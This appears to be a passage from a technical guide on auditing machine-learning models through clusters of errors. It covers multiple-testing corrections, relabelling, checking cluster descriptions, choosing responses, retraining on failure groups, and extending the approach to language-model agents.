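Fresh labels remove the bias from selection, but an auditor who tests many clusters will still confirm some failures by chance. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of eight tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

The usual corrections use each cluster's p-value, which is the chance of seeing at least as many errors as the auditor found if the cluster's true error rate were no higher than the agreed limit. Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm, usually 5%, by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. Holm's version gives the same protection with less strict thresholds. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next with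 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported clusters. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most 5% × r/m, and confirms the first r clusters.

Suppose an auditor takes five suspect clusters to the confirmation stage:

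| Cluster | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Confirmed | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Benjamini–Hochberg is a sensible default when missing a cluster where the model fails would be worse than investigating one the model handles well. Holm's method is better if each confirmed cluster leads to an action that is expensive or hard to reverse.

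Only five tests count here, even if the auditor started with 50 clusters, because the other 45 never reached confirmation. Without fresh labels, all 50 would count and the Bonferroni limit would be 0.001, so a cluster would need six errors in its 20 labels. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding weak subgroups in tabular data, uses a separate validation set partly for this reason. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then applies Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter correction that stays valid when subgroups overlap. Clusters that share no members and have separate samples don't need it.

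These methods require the auditor to know how many tests there will be. Slice Finder, a tool by Chung and colleagues, instead uses alpha-investing, which suits a search that continues indefinitely. The auditor starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses some of it on each test and regains some with each discovery.

Correcting for multiple tests works well together with confirming the results on the second half of the data. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors among the questions so that any pattern would be due to chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, set to a 10% false discovery rate, still selected at least one cluster in 5% to 7% of runs. Checking the selected clusters on the second half reduced this to about 1.5%.

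With a large sample, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so it is also necessary to set a minimum size for the difference. Subbaswamy and colleagues applied Holm's correction to the subgroups of hospital patients described earlier. They also dropped any subgroup whose average loss was less than 0.4 standard deviations above that of other patients.

### Checking the labels

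A cluster can pass both tests because its labels are wrong. Evaluations of search tools demonstrate this unintentionally. Chung and colleagues needed groups with known failures, so they took a model that classified artificial data perfectly and flipped half the labels in certain groups. Subbaswamy and colleagues did much the same, and Slice Finder found their altered group in about 95% of runs. In both cases the model had not changed, and the tools correctly reported that it disagreed with the labels at a high rate.

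A confirmation set will contain the same labeling mistakes if the same annotators follow the same instructions. Someone else should relabel part of it without seeing the model's answers or the original labels. This second check has to include some inputs that the model apparently got right, because rechecking only the apparent errors can lower the measured error rate but not raise it. Suppose the model disagrees with 15 of 60 labels, an apparent error rate of 25%. If a second expert sides with the model on nine of the 15, the rate falls to 10%. If the expert also finds that the model and the original annotator were both wrong on three of the other 45, the rate rises to 15%.

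Faulty data can also make a model's performance on a group look better than it is. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* examines a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. The model seemed to perform much better for Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, and the same happened with a second model. They suggest that earlier biases, such as unequal access to care, can inflate a model's apparent performance on a group. An auditor should be cautious about a cluster where the model seems to perform unusually well, especially if the outcomes come from records that may be incomplete.

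### Whether a cluster's description holds for new inputs

A confirmed error rate applies to the cluster as the algorithm defines it. People usually want a description, such as "stop signs in snow", so they can collect more examples or warn users. But the model may do well on other inputs that fit the description, as with the business stories that named a country.

A cluster is most likely to overfit to a few errors when an algorithm has used the errors to form the groups. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, warn that clusters of validation errors can "spuriously overfit to a few mispredicted examples", citing a user study by Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites the same study for a similar warning, so the two are not independent evidence. The study itself measured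 whether people described clusters correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues offer overfitting as an explanation for the wrong descriptions, because a tool that looks for many errors may pick an unrepresentative part of a larger group.

Gao and colleagues also tested descriptions of error groups by collecting new pictures that fitted them. They used Domino to group an image classifier's errors on six kinds of object, such as bananas and brooms, and had other models describe the groups. They then searched five billion pictures and checked the first 50 that fitted each description. For comparison, they tested descriptions from AdaVision, their own tool, which helps a person search for failures and refine the description along the way.

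| Pictures tested | Failure rate, stronger classifier | Failure rate, weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description, such as "a photo of a banana" | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, two ways of writing descriptions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 20.4% and 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

For the stronger classifier, Domino's descriptions led to failures about six times as often as the plain description, so Gao and colleagues' description of Domino's rates as close to the baselines is fair only for the weaker one. The rates look ordinary only beside the 11.5% failure rate on the original test set, which counted an answer as wrong if it named a different object that was also in the picture. Domino's averages also leave out descriptions that made no sense or missed the intended object, which were 62% of those written one way and 33% of those written the other. AdaVision had an advantage because its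 users had already searched the same picture collection, although the researchers excluded pictures those users had seen.

One description, "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", was clear, but the stronger classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that fitted it. An accurate description of the pictures in a cluster can still omit whatever caused the errors.

### The user study of Johnson and colleagues

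Johnson and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to work out where an image model failed. The study covered five kinds of object that the model detected in everyday photographs: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and another algorithm, PlaneSpot, each supplied 20 groups of pictures. PlaneSpot clusters pictures using the model's representations and its confidence. As a baseline, the researchers made 20 groups by picking the model's errors at random.

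Each student saw 12 groups, 20 pictures at a time, without knowing where they came from, and described where the model seemed to do badly. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 descriptions. The researchers then used CLIP to find other pictures that fitted each description, and checked up to 40 by eye. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical pictures of the same object. They found enough matching pictures to judge 136 of the descriptions.

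| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions | Standard error | Pictures fitting the description, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Students who looked at random errors were right about a third of the time, so a clustering tool is worth using only if people are right more often with it.

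How easy a group was to describe, measured by the number of pictures that fitted the description, had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct (0.06). Even when at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, only 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as for the two algorithms overall. The three students gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

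The study is good evidence that plausible descriptions need testing, but weak evidence about which algorithm is better. Its standard errors are about the size expected from 40 to 50 independent descriptions per method. But the descriptions were not independent, since each student wrote 12 and each group received three, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The study covers one model, and its participants were not experts in the subject of the pictures. CLIP was used both to form Domino's groups and to find the test pictures, which may have helped Domino.

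The way the researchers found new pictures also affected the results. The model was right on 58% of all broccoli pictures but on 88% of the 100 that CLIP ranked as most typical. In a small test with five descriptions, a different way of ranking pictures lowered accuracy on the matching ones from 47% to 30%, a drop almost as large as the 20 points needed to count a description as correct. An auditor should therefore avoid testing a description only on its best matches. It is safer to take a random sample of deployment inputs, have someone pick out the ones that fit the description, and get labels for those.

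*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a further check. A model that handles both text and images scores how well each input fits the description, and errors should become more common as the score rises. The test is sensible, but the main version uses the steepest rise found in any stretch of the data, which brings back the problem of picking an extreme result. The paper also offers a version based on rank correlation, with a significance test.

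Other human evaluations have not settled the matter. In Gao and colleagues' own study, 40 participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision's suggestions as without them, but the study did not score the accuracy of each person's explanation. In the protocol for *Divisi* (2025), another search tool, participants look for airline passengers whose satisfaction a model predicts badly, and say how useful the tool would be in their work. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that no standard evaluation exists, partly because people define the features of the same inputs very differently.

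### Choosing a response

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, list four possible responses for a hospital: proceed, gather more data or validate further, restrict use or add safeguards, and pause or retire the model. They argue that no single numerical threshold can suit every use, so the hospital should set its own limits in advance, according to how serious the errors would be. Applied to clusters, their four responses might look like this:

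| Evidence from fresh labels | Response |
|---|---|
| The error rate is very probably below the limit | Proceed |
| The rate could be above or below the limit, and errors are minor | Proceed while collecting more labels |
| The rate could be above or below the limit, and errors are serious | Refer these inputs to a person while collecting more labels |
| The rate is very probably above the limit, and new members are easy to recognise | Withhold the model's answers for this cluster, or refer its inputs to a person |
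| The rate is very probably above the limit, errors are serious, and new members are hard to recognise | Restrict a wider group that can be recognised, or pause the model |

Retraining may follow any of the last three, but the auditor still has to decide what happens to new inputs in the meantime.

For referral, the decision depends on costs. Let r be the cluster's error rate, s the error rate of the person who would take over, h the harm from one error and c the cost of one referral. Referral is worthwhile if

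(r − s) × h > c

The cluster's size is not in the formula, but it determines the total harm and the total work, and therefore which cluster to deal with first. If the person makes no errors, avoiding one error takes 1.7 referrals in cluster C, compared with 10 in B, 25 in A and 50 among familiar inputs.

These figures assume that the system can recognise new members perfectly. Suppose it recognises 90% of C but also refers 1% of all other inputs by mistake. It will refer 450 inputs from C and 995 others, and avoid about 292 errors. That is about five referrals for each error avoided, three times as many as before, because C is so small that 1% of the other inputs outnumber it. If the system could not recognise C at all, the hospital could refer everything in A, B and C, at about nine referrals per error avoided. The auditor should measure how well the system recognises members before recommending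 a restriction.

Harm per error is harder to estimate, because people may ignore or correct a wrong answer. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a review of a language model used in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers judged its advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure and no serious adverse events related to the model. But in another study the paper cites, biased advice from a model lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations of the advice did not significantly help. When a hospital refers a failure group to a person, it is therefore safer not to show that person the model's answer.

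### What the audit report has to state

*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) recommends that subgroup audits report their assumptions, statistical power and any correction for multiple tests alongside their estimates. For a cluster-level audit, this means stating how many clusters the auditor examined, including those that showed nothing unusual. The report should also keep the labels used to find a suspect cluster separate from those used to confirm the failure, and state how large a failure had to be for the confirmation set to detect it.

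The report needs to list unsampled clusters and inputs the algorithm left unclustered, with their share of the deployment data. Suppose these make up 1.6% of all inputs, and errors in the sampled clusters amount to 2.2% of all inputs. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 2.2% to 3.8%, before allowing for sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital with too few cases from one group of patients to test a chest X-ray model on them. The hospital should record a gap in the evidence instead of assuming the model is safe for that group, and may require radiologists to review the group's X-rays more closely.

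A good overall result does not fill such a gap. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a model that must show an error rate below 5%. The model is wrong on 15% of a group that makes up 1% of inputs, and on 2% of the rest. An audit of 400 random inputs passes it 85% of the time. If the auditor sampled every group in proportion to its size, certifying the small group separately would take 31,200 labels, only 312 of them from that group.

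The overall error rate also depends on the mix of inputs, so the report should give each cluster's share and the dates it covers. In the running example, if cluster C grew from 0.5% to 5% of inputs, replacing familiar ones, the overall error rate would rise from 2.47% to 5.08% even though the model and its error rate in every cluster stayed the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues show a similar effect with their hospital model, whose AUC was 0.986 for all patients but 0.919 for the worst-performing 5%, where the weak subgroups were much more common.

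This makes an overall rate easy to manipulate. In simulations for *Conformance as a Distribution*, developers who could misstate the expected mix of inputs without penalty raised their chance of passing from 2% to 48%. If the report gives a separate error rate for each cluster, a hospital can weight those rates by the share of its own inputs in each cluster. The result will be reliable only if the hospital's inputs in each cluster resemble the ones the auditor labelled there, so a cluster that has grown quickly needs new labels.

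## Retraining on a cluster or on all the data

Once the auditor confirms a failure group, developers have a reason to retrain the model and some labelled examples to use. Suppose the auditor in the running example labels all 500 inputs from cluster C and keeps 150 for testing, which leaves 350 for training. Labelling 350 random deployment inputs instead would add only about two examples from C. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every input, so training it on C can also change its answers to the other 99,500 inputs.

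### Ways to use the new labels

| Method | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Train further on the cluster alone | A short training run | The model gets worse on other inputs |
| Add the cluster to the old training data | The old data and a long training run | A small cluster has little effect |
| Retrain only the last layer | A very short training run | The representation doesn't separate the failures |
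| Give more weight to groups that do badly | Group membership for all the training data | The model overfits small groups or loses accuracy elsewhere |
| Send the cluster to a separate model | A second model and a rule for recognising members | Inputs go to the wrong model |

When a network trains on new examples alone, it can lose much of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix in old examples. He, Ribeiro and Khani (2023), in *Targeted Data Generation*, added one or two old training examples for each new one. Using all the old data is safer, but it dilutes the new examples. If there are 10,000 old examples, the 350 from C make up only 3% of the mixture. Developers can repeat the new examples to give them more influence, though copies add no variety.

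Retraining only the last layer changes how the model uses its representation but not the representation itself. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, cite evidence that networks often learn the relevant features even when they rely mostly on a shortcut. In that case, this method may be enough, and it takes little compute. Their version selects inputs that the model scores close to zero for a class, clusters them and retrains the last layer on the selected data. In a test with simple shapes, where most squares in the training data were on the left, the six images with the highest scores for "square" showed no sign of this shortcut. Of six images with scores near zero, three were other shapes on the left. Selecting borderline inputs would miss white dogs that a model classifies as cats with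 high confidence.

Group-robust training changes the goal. If Lₖ is the average loss in group k and wₖ is the group's share of the training data, ordinary training minimises the first of these quantities and group-robust training the second:

Σ wₖLₖ  or  max over k of Lₖ

Suppose the training data have the same mix as the deployment data, and the loss is the error rate. Suppose also that a change to the model would lower the error rate in C from 60% to 20% and raise it on familiar inputs from 2% to 2.3%. The change would remove 200 errors and add 285, so ordinary training would not make it, but group-robust training would. Hazy Research (2020) illustrates the same conflict with two classes, each containing one large group and one rare group. The straight boundary that best separates the large groups puts both rare groups on the wrong side. The robust boundary has lower average accuracy but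 higher accuracy on the worst group.

The standard version of this method needs to know which group each training example belongs to. Sohoni et al. (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, estimate the groups instead. Their method, GEORGE, trains a model normally, clusters its representations to find likely subclasses, and then trains a second model to do well on the worst cluster. Without any subclass labels, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 15 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

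Reweighting can't help a group that is missing from the training data, as C is. It also fails when a shortcut has no exceptions. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that a misleading feature can correlate perfectly with the label. If every collapsed lung in the training data had a chest drain and no healthy lung did, there would be no counterexamples to give more weight to. In both cases, developers have to collect new examples first.

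A separate model for C would leave the original model's answers to all other inputs unchanged if the system could recognise C perfectly. The recognition rule from the previous section catches 90% of C but also picks up 1% of other inputs, or 995 of them. Suppose the new model is wrong on 10% of C and, because it was trained only on C, on 30% of other inputs. Errors in C fall from 300 to 75, but errors among the 995 misdirected inputs rise from about 22 to about 299, so the system makes about 50 more errors overall. Training the new model on the old data as well, or using a stricter rule, would reduce this problem.

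### What training on part of a cluster repairs

If a cluster of errors has one cause, training on some of its members should correct the rest. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this with two networks that classify small pictures of animals and vehicles. They retrained each network separately for each of its ten largest error clusters, using the original training data plus a random 85% of the cluster. They then tested it on the remaining 15% and on the other error clusters, and repeated this five times with different random selections. On average, the two retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the held-out pictures, compared with 28% and 30% of the pictures in other clusters. Before retraining, they had misclassified all of these pictures.

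Zhang and colleagues used the same test in their 2026 comparison of selection methods, with three randomly chosen clusters for each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Gain on the held-out part of the cluster | Gain on other error clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67 points | 21 points |
| Steering images | 87 points | 19 points |
| Android apps | 81 points | 32 points |
| Film reviews | 79 points | 16 points |

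The difference between the columns is large for every dataset, which is good evidence that errors in one cluster have something in common that a model can learn. It is much weaker evidence that retraining on a cluster improves the model, because both tests used only inputs that the original model had got wrong. They could not detect whether retraining made the model fail on inputs it used to get right.

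That damage can be larger than the gain. Suppose a model is right on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs, and retraining corrects 250 of its 1,000 errors but spoils 270 of its correct answers. Accuracy on the old errors would rise by 25 points, while accuracy on all inputs would fall from 90% to 89.8%. Random variation between training runs may also explain part of the gains on other clusters. The same network trained again from a different random start usually makes somewhat different errors, so some of the old ones disappear. Neither study measured how many errors disappeared this way.

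Two details of the earlier experiment may have made its results look better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the pictures using features that included each picture's correct class and the network's answer, so a cluster might consist mostly of cats that the network called dogs. A network that had just learned to answer "cat" more often would do well on the rest of that cluster and badly on dogs. The clusters also contained pictures from the original training data that the network had misclassified, and the researchers don't mention removing the held-out pictures from that data before retraining. This probably matters less, because the network had already failed to learn these pictures once.

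### New data alone or with the old data

Zhang and colleagues also compared retraining on newly labelled inputs alone with retraining on old and new data together, with 50 to 200 new labels. For networks that predict a steering angle from an image of the road, retraining on both raised accuracy by an average of 3.72 points, compared with 1.67 for new data alone. Accuracy here means 100% minus a measure of the typical error in the angle. For networks that detect malicious Android apps, new data alone did better in 25 of 28 comparisons, by an average of 0.95 points.

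The steering result depends on one of the eight test settings, where half the images had small changes designed to fool the network. Training on old and new data together produced a gain of about 28 points there, compared with 8 for new data alone. Across the other seven settings, new data alone produced a slightly higher average gain (0.78 points, compared with 0.27). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the apps are different because each one is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, almost all of them "no", and a small change in the pattern can make an app malicious. Training on new data alone may help a network focus on such patterns. But the differences are small, and it would be unwise to generalize from them.

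The choice of inputs mattered much more. From the 2019 Android apps, distance-based surprise had selected only ones that the network misclassified. Retraining on those apps alone lowered the network's accuracy on the remaining apps by 28 points, while retraining on randomly selected ones raised it by 0.76 points. Across all the classification tasks, this method was the best at exposing errors but the worst at choosing inputs for retraining, with an average change in accuracy of −0.28 points. Training only on misclassified inputs probably teaches a model to reverse its answers, including many correct ones. Developers who retrain on cluster C should therefore include the 40% of its inputs that the model already gets right.

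Retraining on ordinary test data or mildly altered inputs raised accuracy only slightly and sometimes lowered it, whichever method selected the inputs. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model had already learned these inputs well, so more of them provided no new information. But when digits were altered to fool the network, retraining on even a random selection of them raised accuracy by 38 points.

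Random selection also did well overall. It gained an average of 4.04 points across all 30 settings, compared with 4.46 for the best of the other 14 methods. Developers who only want higher overall accuracy can label a random sample and lose very little. But overall accuracy barely reflects accuracy on C, because C is so small.

### Choosing new images by cluster or at random

HUDD and SAFE, the two methods that group a network's errors by likely cause, also select images for retraining. Developers collect a large pool of unlabelled images, and the method picks the ones closest to the known error clusters. People label these images, and the network trains on the old data plus repeated copies of the new images. Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD's selection with a random selection of the same number of images from the pool, and Attaoui and colleagues added SAFE to the comparison.

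| Task | Labels (HUDD) | Accuracy before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 1,615 | 95.95% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Closed eyes | 160 | 88.03% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 481 | 44.07% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Facial landmarks | 502 | 44.99% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 704 | 81.65% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
| Eyeglasses | 258 | 84.12% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

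HUDD raised accuracy by 0.28 to 30.24 points and SAFE by 0.79 to 34.18, but most of these gains came from having more data. On four of the six tasks, retraining on random images gave over 90% of HUDD's improvement. HUDD beat random images by 0.3 to 2.1 points, and SAFE beat them by 0.5 to 5.3. SAFE's largest advantage, on facial landmarks, may come partly from using 659 labels instead of 502. When Fahmy and colleagues kept only the random images that the network got wrong, the results were about the same as with all of them.

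The head pose and facial landmark networks improved so much because their training data clearly had too few faces. Both had trained on simulated images of only six faces and were tested on a seventh. The new images showed two more faces, so almost any selection from them would have added the missing variety. When training data lacks a whole kind of input, collecting examples of it matters more than choosing cleverly among them.

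These comparisons probably favour the cluster methods a little. Both studies formed clusters from errors on the test set, picked new images that resembled those errors, and then measured accuracy on the same test set. A fresh test set would show whether the advantage holds for new inputs. Both studies also report only overall accuracy after retraining, so it is unclear whether accuracy improved more on the clusters than on other images, which is the main reason to select images by cluster.

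### Predicting which clusters more data will help

Collecting more examples of a cluster is a waste of money if the model can't learn from them, and harmful if they make it worse elsewhere. Targeted Data Generation, the method from He and colleagues, tests for both problems before anyone collects new data. Developers split a labelled cluster in two, retrain the model M on its old data plus the first half, and call the result M′. They then calculate two quantities:

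generalization = accuracy of M′ on the second half − accuracy of M on the second half

interference = accuracy of M on all validation data − accuracy of M′ on all validation data

High generalization means the model can learn something from the cluster that carries over to unseen members. Generalization is low if the model has already learned all it can, if the inputs are too hard, or if the members have nothing in common. High interference means training on the cluster worsens the model's overall performance. The best clusters to retrain on have high generalization and near-zero or negative interference.

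He and colleagues applied this to three language tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether two questions from a website mean the same thing. For the first two, clusters based on the model's own representation had positive generalization and almost no interference. Clusters based on a general-purpose text representation gained little from more training because the errors were spread almost randomly across them. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found the opposite for photographs, so developers may have to try both representations.

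In some clusters of film reviews, every input had the same correct label. Training on these clusters raised accuracy on their unseen members by 13 points on average, but lowered accuracy on the validation data by 19 points. The model had probably just learned to give one answer more often. The training would have looked successful if the model had been tested only on its old errors.

On the question pairs, every way of clustering led to high interference. He et al. found inconsistent labels in the data. For example, "Why is Deadpool so overrated" and "Is Deadpool overrated" counted as the same question, but "What makes life worth living?" and "Is life worth it?" did not. They tried adding data anyway and saw no benefit, so the method had correctly rejected these clusters. Correcting the labels would have been more useful than adding data.

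For the other two tasks, they chose 12 clusters with high error rates and gave each to a volunteer for 90 minutes. GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, wrote sentences similar to those in the cluster. The volunteer labelled them and added those the model being tested got wrong. The next table compares the results with group-robust training on the same clusters and an automatic tool that rephrased existing examples.

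| Data tested | Before | Group-robust | Rephrased examples | New examples, one cluster at a time | New examples, all clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 2 weak clusters | 81.45% | 80.37% | 80.02% | 83.60% | 83.00% |
| Reviews, all | 93.77% | 93.49% | 92.26% | not tested | 94.32% |
| Sentence pairs, 10 weak clusters | 60.57% | 58.57% | 53.32% | 65.03% | 64.85% |
| Sentence pairs, all | 93.46% | 93.46% | 86.45% | not tested | 93.62% |

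Only adding new examples improved both the weak clusters and overall accuracy. Group-robust training is designed to help the worst group, but it slightly lowered average accuracy on the weak clusters, and on one of them accuracy fell from 54% to 31%. The clusters may have been too small for extra weight to teach the model anything general. Targeted Data Generation seems to need both of its parts, targeting weak clusters and generating new examples. On the reviews, retraining on the weak clusters without new examples gave 80.45%, and generating examples from random reviews gave 78.91%.

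The improvements are less certain than they look in the table. The overall review figures come from about 436 reviews, so the gain of 0.55 points is only two or three reviews. Some clusters were also tiny. One rose from 53.85% to 61.54%, the change that one more correct answer out of 13 would produce. He and colleagues write that all the clusters improved when they combined the new data, but their figures show no change for three of the ten clusters of sentence pairs.

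New examples from one cluster also affected results on others. The score on one cluster of sentence pairs rose from 56% to 67% when the model trained on new examples from that cluster alone, but stayed at 56% when it trained on new examples from all ten. Another cluster improved only with the combined data. He and colleagues suggest that a word such as "American" may matter differently in reviews about technology and reviews about international relations, so examples from one cluster can mislead the model about the other. Their interference measure compares a cluster only with the original data, so it can't detect such conflicts in advance.

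They recommend this kind of repair as a last step, for a model that is already good and has a few weak groups. If there are many weak groups, the model probably hasn't trained well enough in general, and developers should first improve the data or the whole model. They should do the same if the correct answers have changed for every kind of input.

### Repairing one shortcut and strengthening another

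Interference can also occur because a model has learned several shortcuts. Suppose most training X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, and most also come from a portable scanner that leaves a small mark on the image. An auditor finds that the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains, so the developers add 350 X-rays of such cases, all from the portable scanner. The drain is now a less reliable sign of a collapsed lung, and the scanner's mark is a more reliable one. The retrained model may do better on the failure group by relying on the mark, but raise more false alarms for healthy patients examined with the portable scanner.

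Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that existing repair methods do have this effect. They built UrbanCars, a collection of pictures in which the task is to recognise the type of car, but the background and a second object also predict the answer. The 8,000 training pictures contain equal numbers of each type of car, so any imbalance comes from the two shortcuts. Methods that made models rely less on one shortcut made them rely more on the other, and they found the same problem on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut.

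Later work has not solved the problem. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts at once. It found that when a strong shortcut and a weak one occurred together, a model's performance was between its performance with each alone, and it says that the effects of such interactions are still unknown. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) considers repairs that edit the training examples without changing the correct answer, for instance by replacing a picture's background or removing a watermark. Developers increasingly use generative models to make these edits, but real data contain several shortcuts, and any set of edits covers only some of them.

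*Peel, Don't Whack* also cites a more basic obstacle, which is that two causal explanations of the label can fit the same training data perfectly but disagree about which feature will remain reliable in use. In that case, no analysis of the training data alone can show whether the drain or the lung itself is the shortcut. Labeled data from deployment can show this if it includes patients for whom the two features predict different labels, and a failure group is likely to contain such patients.

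### Testing the retrained model

After the developers retrain the model, the auditor needs newly labeled inputs from the repaired cluster, the other clusters and the familiar data. None of these inputs should have been used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. If the developers try five ways of retraining and keep the version that does best on the confirmation set, that version's score on the set will be too high, for the same reason that the worst of 50 clusters looks worse than it is.

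The test inputs from the repaired cluster must include some that the old model got right. With the 150 inputs kept back from C, the auditor could measure a new error rate of 10% to within about five points. The auditor should also keep the old definition of the cluster. If the cluster came from the audited model's own representation, retraining will have changed that representation, and inputs may appear to join or leave the cluster. The auditor can avoid this by using the old model to decide which inputs belong to C.

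Damage to performance on familiar inputs is much harder to measure. A 0.3-point increase in the error rate on those inputs would cancel almost all the benefit of repairing C, but a random sample of a few hundred inputs can't detect a change that small.

The auditor can do much better by running both models on all the familiar inputs, which requires no labels. Where the two models give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so those inputs can't change the comparison. The auditor only needs to label a random sample of the inputs on which they disagree. If there are D disagreements, the change in the number of errors is

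D × (share that only the old model got right − share that only the new model got right)

Suppose the models disagree on 2% of the familiar inputs, or 1,900 of them. The auditor labels 200 of these and finds that only the old model was right on 110, only the new model was right on 80, and both were wrong on ten. The new model therefore makes an estimated 1,900 × (0.55 − 0.40) = 285 more errors, which raises the error rate on familiar inputs by 0.3 percentage points. The margin of error is about 0.27 points either way. If the auditor had spread the 200 labels over all the familiar inputs, the margin would be nearly 2 points, because the models would disagree on only about four of the labeled inputs.

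The same method works for clusters A and B. They have only 3,000 and 1,500 inputs, so the auditor may be able to label every disagreement, which would eliminate sampling error. The auditor should look closely at the inputs that only the old model got right, and cluster them if there are enough. If they are scattered, the developers can weigh their number against the errors removed from C. If many of them are healthy patients from one scanner, the repair has probably strengthened another shortcut, and those patients are a new suspect cluster that needs its own confirmation set.

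## Applying the method to language models and agents

A language model answers in free text, and many answers to the same prompt can be acceptable. An agent, a language model that also uses tools such as a search engine or a booking system, may take dozens of steps to finish one task. An auditor usually has no stored correct answer to compare with these outputs, so a label here is a judgment of whether the output was acceptable.

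The auditor also has to decide what counts as one input, such as a message or a whole conversation or, for an agent, a single step or a whole task. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, describe uncertainty about the smallest unit as an obstacle to labelling agents' records. The choice greatly affects the error rate. An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong will fail about 45% of 30-step tasks (1 − 0.98^30), if its errors are independent and any error ruins the task.

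### Choosing what counts as familiar

Auditors can rarely obtain a language model's training data, which also cover too many subjects to have a clear boundary. It is more practical to compare prompts with an earlier evaluation set or last month's traffic. A prompt unlike those in the evaluation set is one that the tests did not cover, while a prompt unlike earlier traffic is a sign that people have started to use the model differently. In both cases, the model may have seen plenty of similar text in training.

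*Trace2Eval* (2026) compares SWE-bench, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, with real use of coding agents. It sampled 20,000 records of coding agents at work in June and July 2026, of which 14,603 concerned code, and labelled these using 171 categories covering the type of task, the situation, the technical field and the user's role. SWE-bench concentrates more on debugging than the real requests did, so a good score on it is weaker evidence of how well an agent does the other work people give it.

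The researchers then chose 129 tasks with roughly the same mix as the traffic. That is too few to measure each category separately. They also preferred tasks that distinguish strong agents from weak ones, so the failure rate on these tasks may not match the rate in real use.

Prompts can form different groups depending on what the auditor compares. Suppose an airline's agent quotes the wrong price for changing a flight. The auditor could group this case by topic with other questions about flights, by skill with other prompts that require applying fare rules, or by type of failure with other invented figures. The auditor can group prompts by topic or skill before labelling anything, but needs to know about the errors to group by type of failure.

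### Clio: conversations grouped by topic

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its Claude models without having people read them. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Another network turns the summaries into representations, and k-means groups them.
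3. A language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. The system removes clusters with too few conversations or users, and a model removes any whose description still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the remaining clusters, often thousands, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

Clio put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so grouping is far cheaper than labelling.

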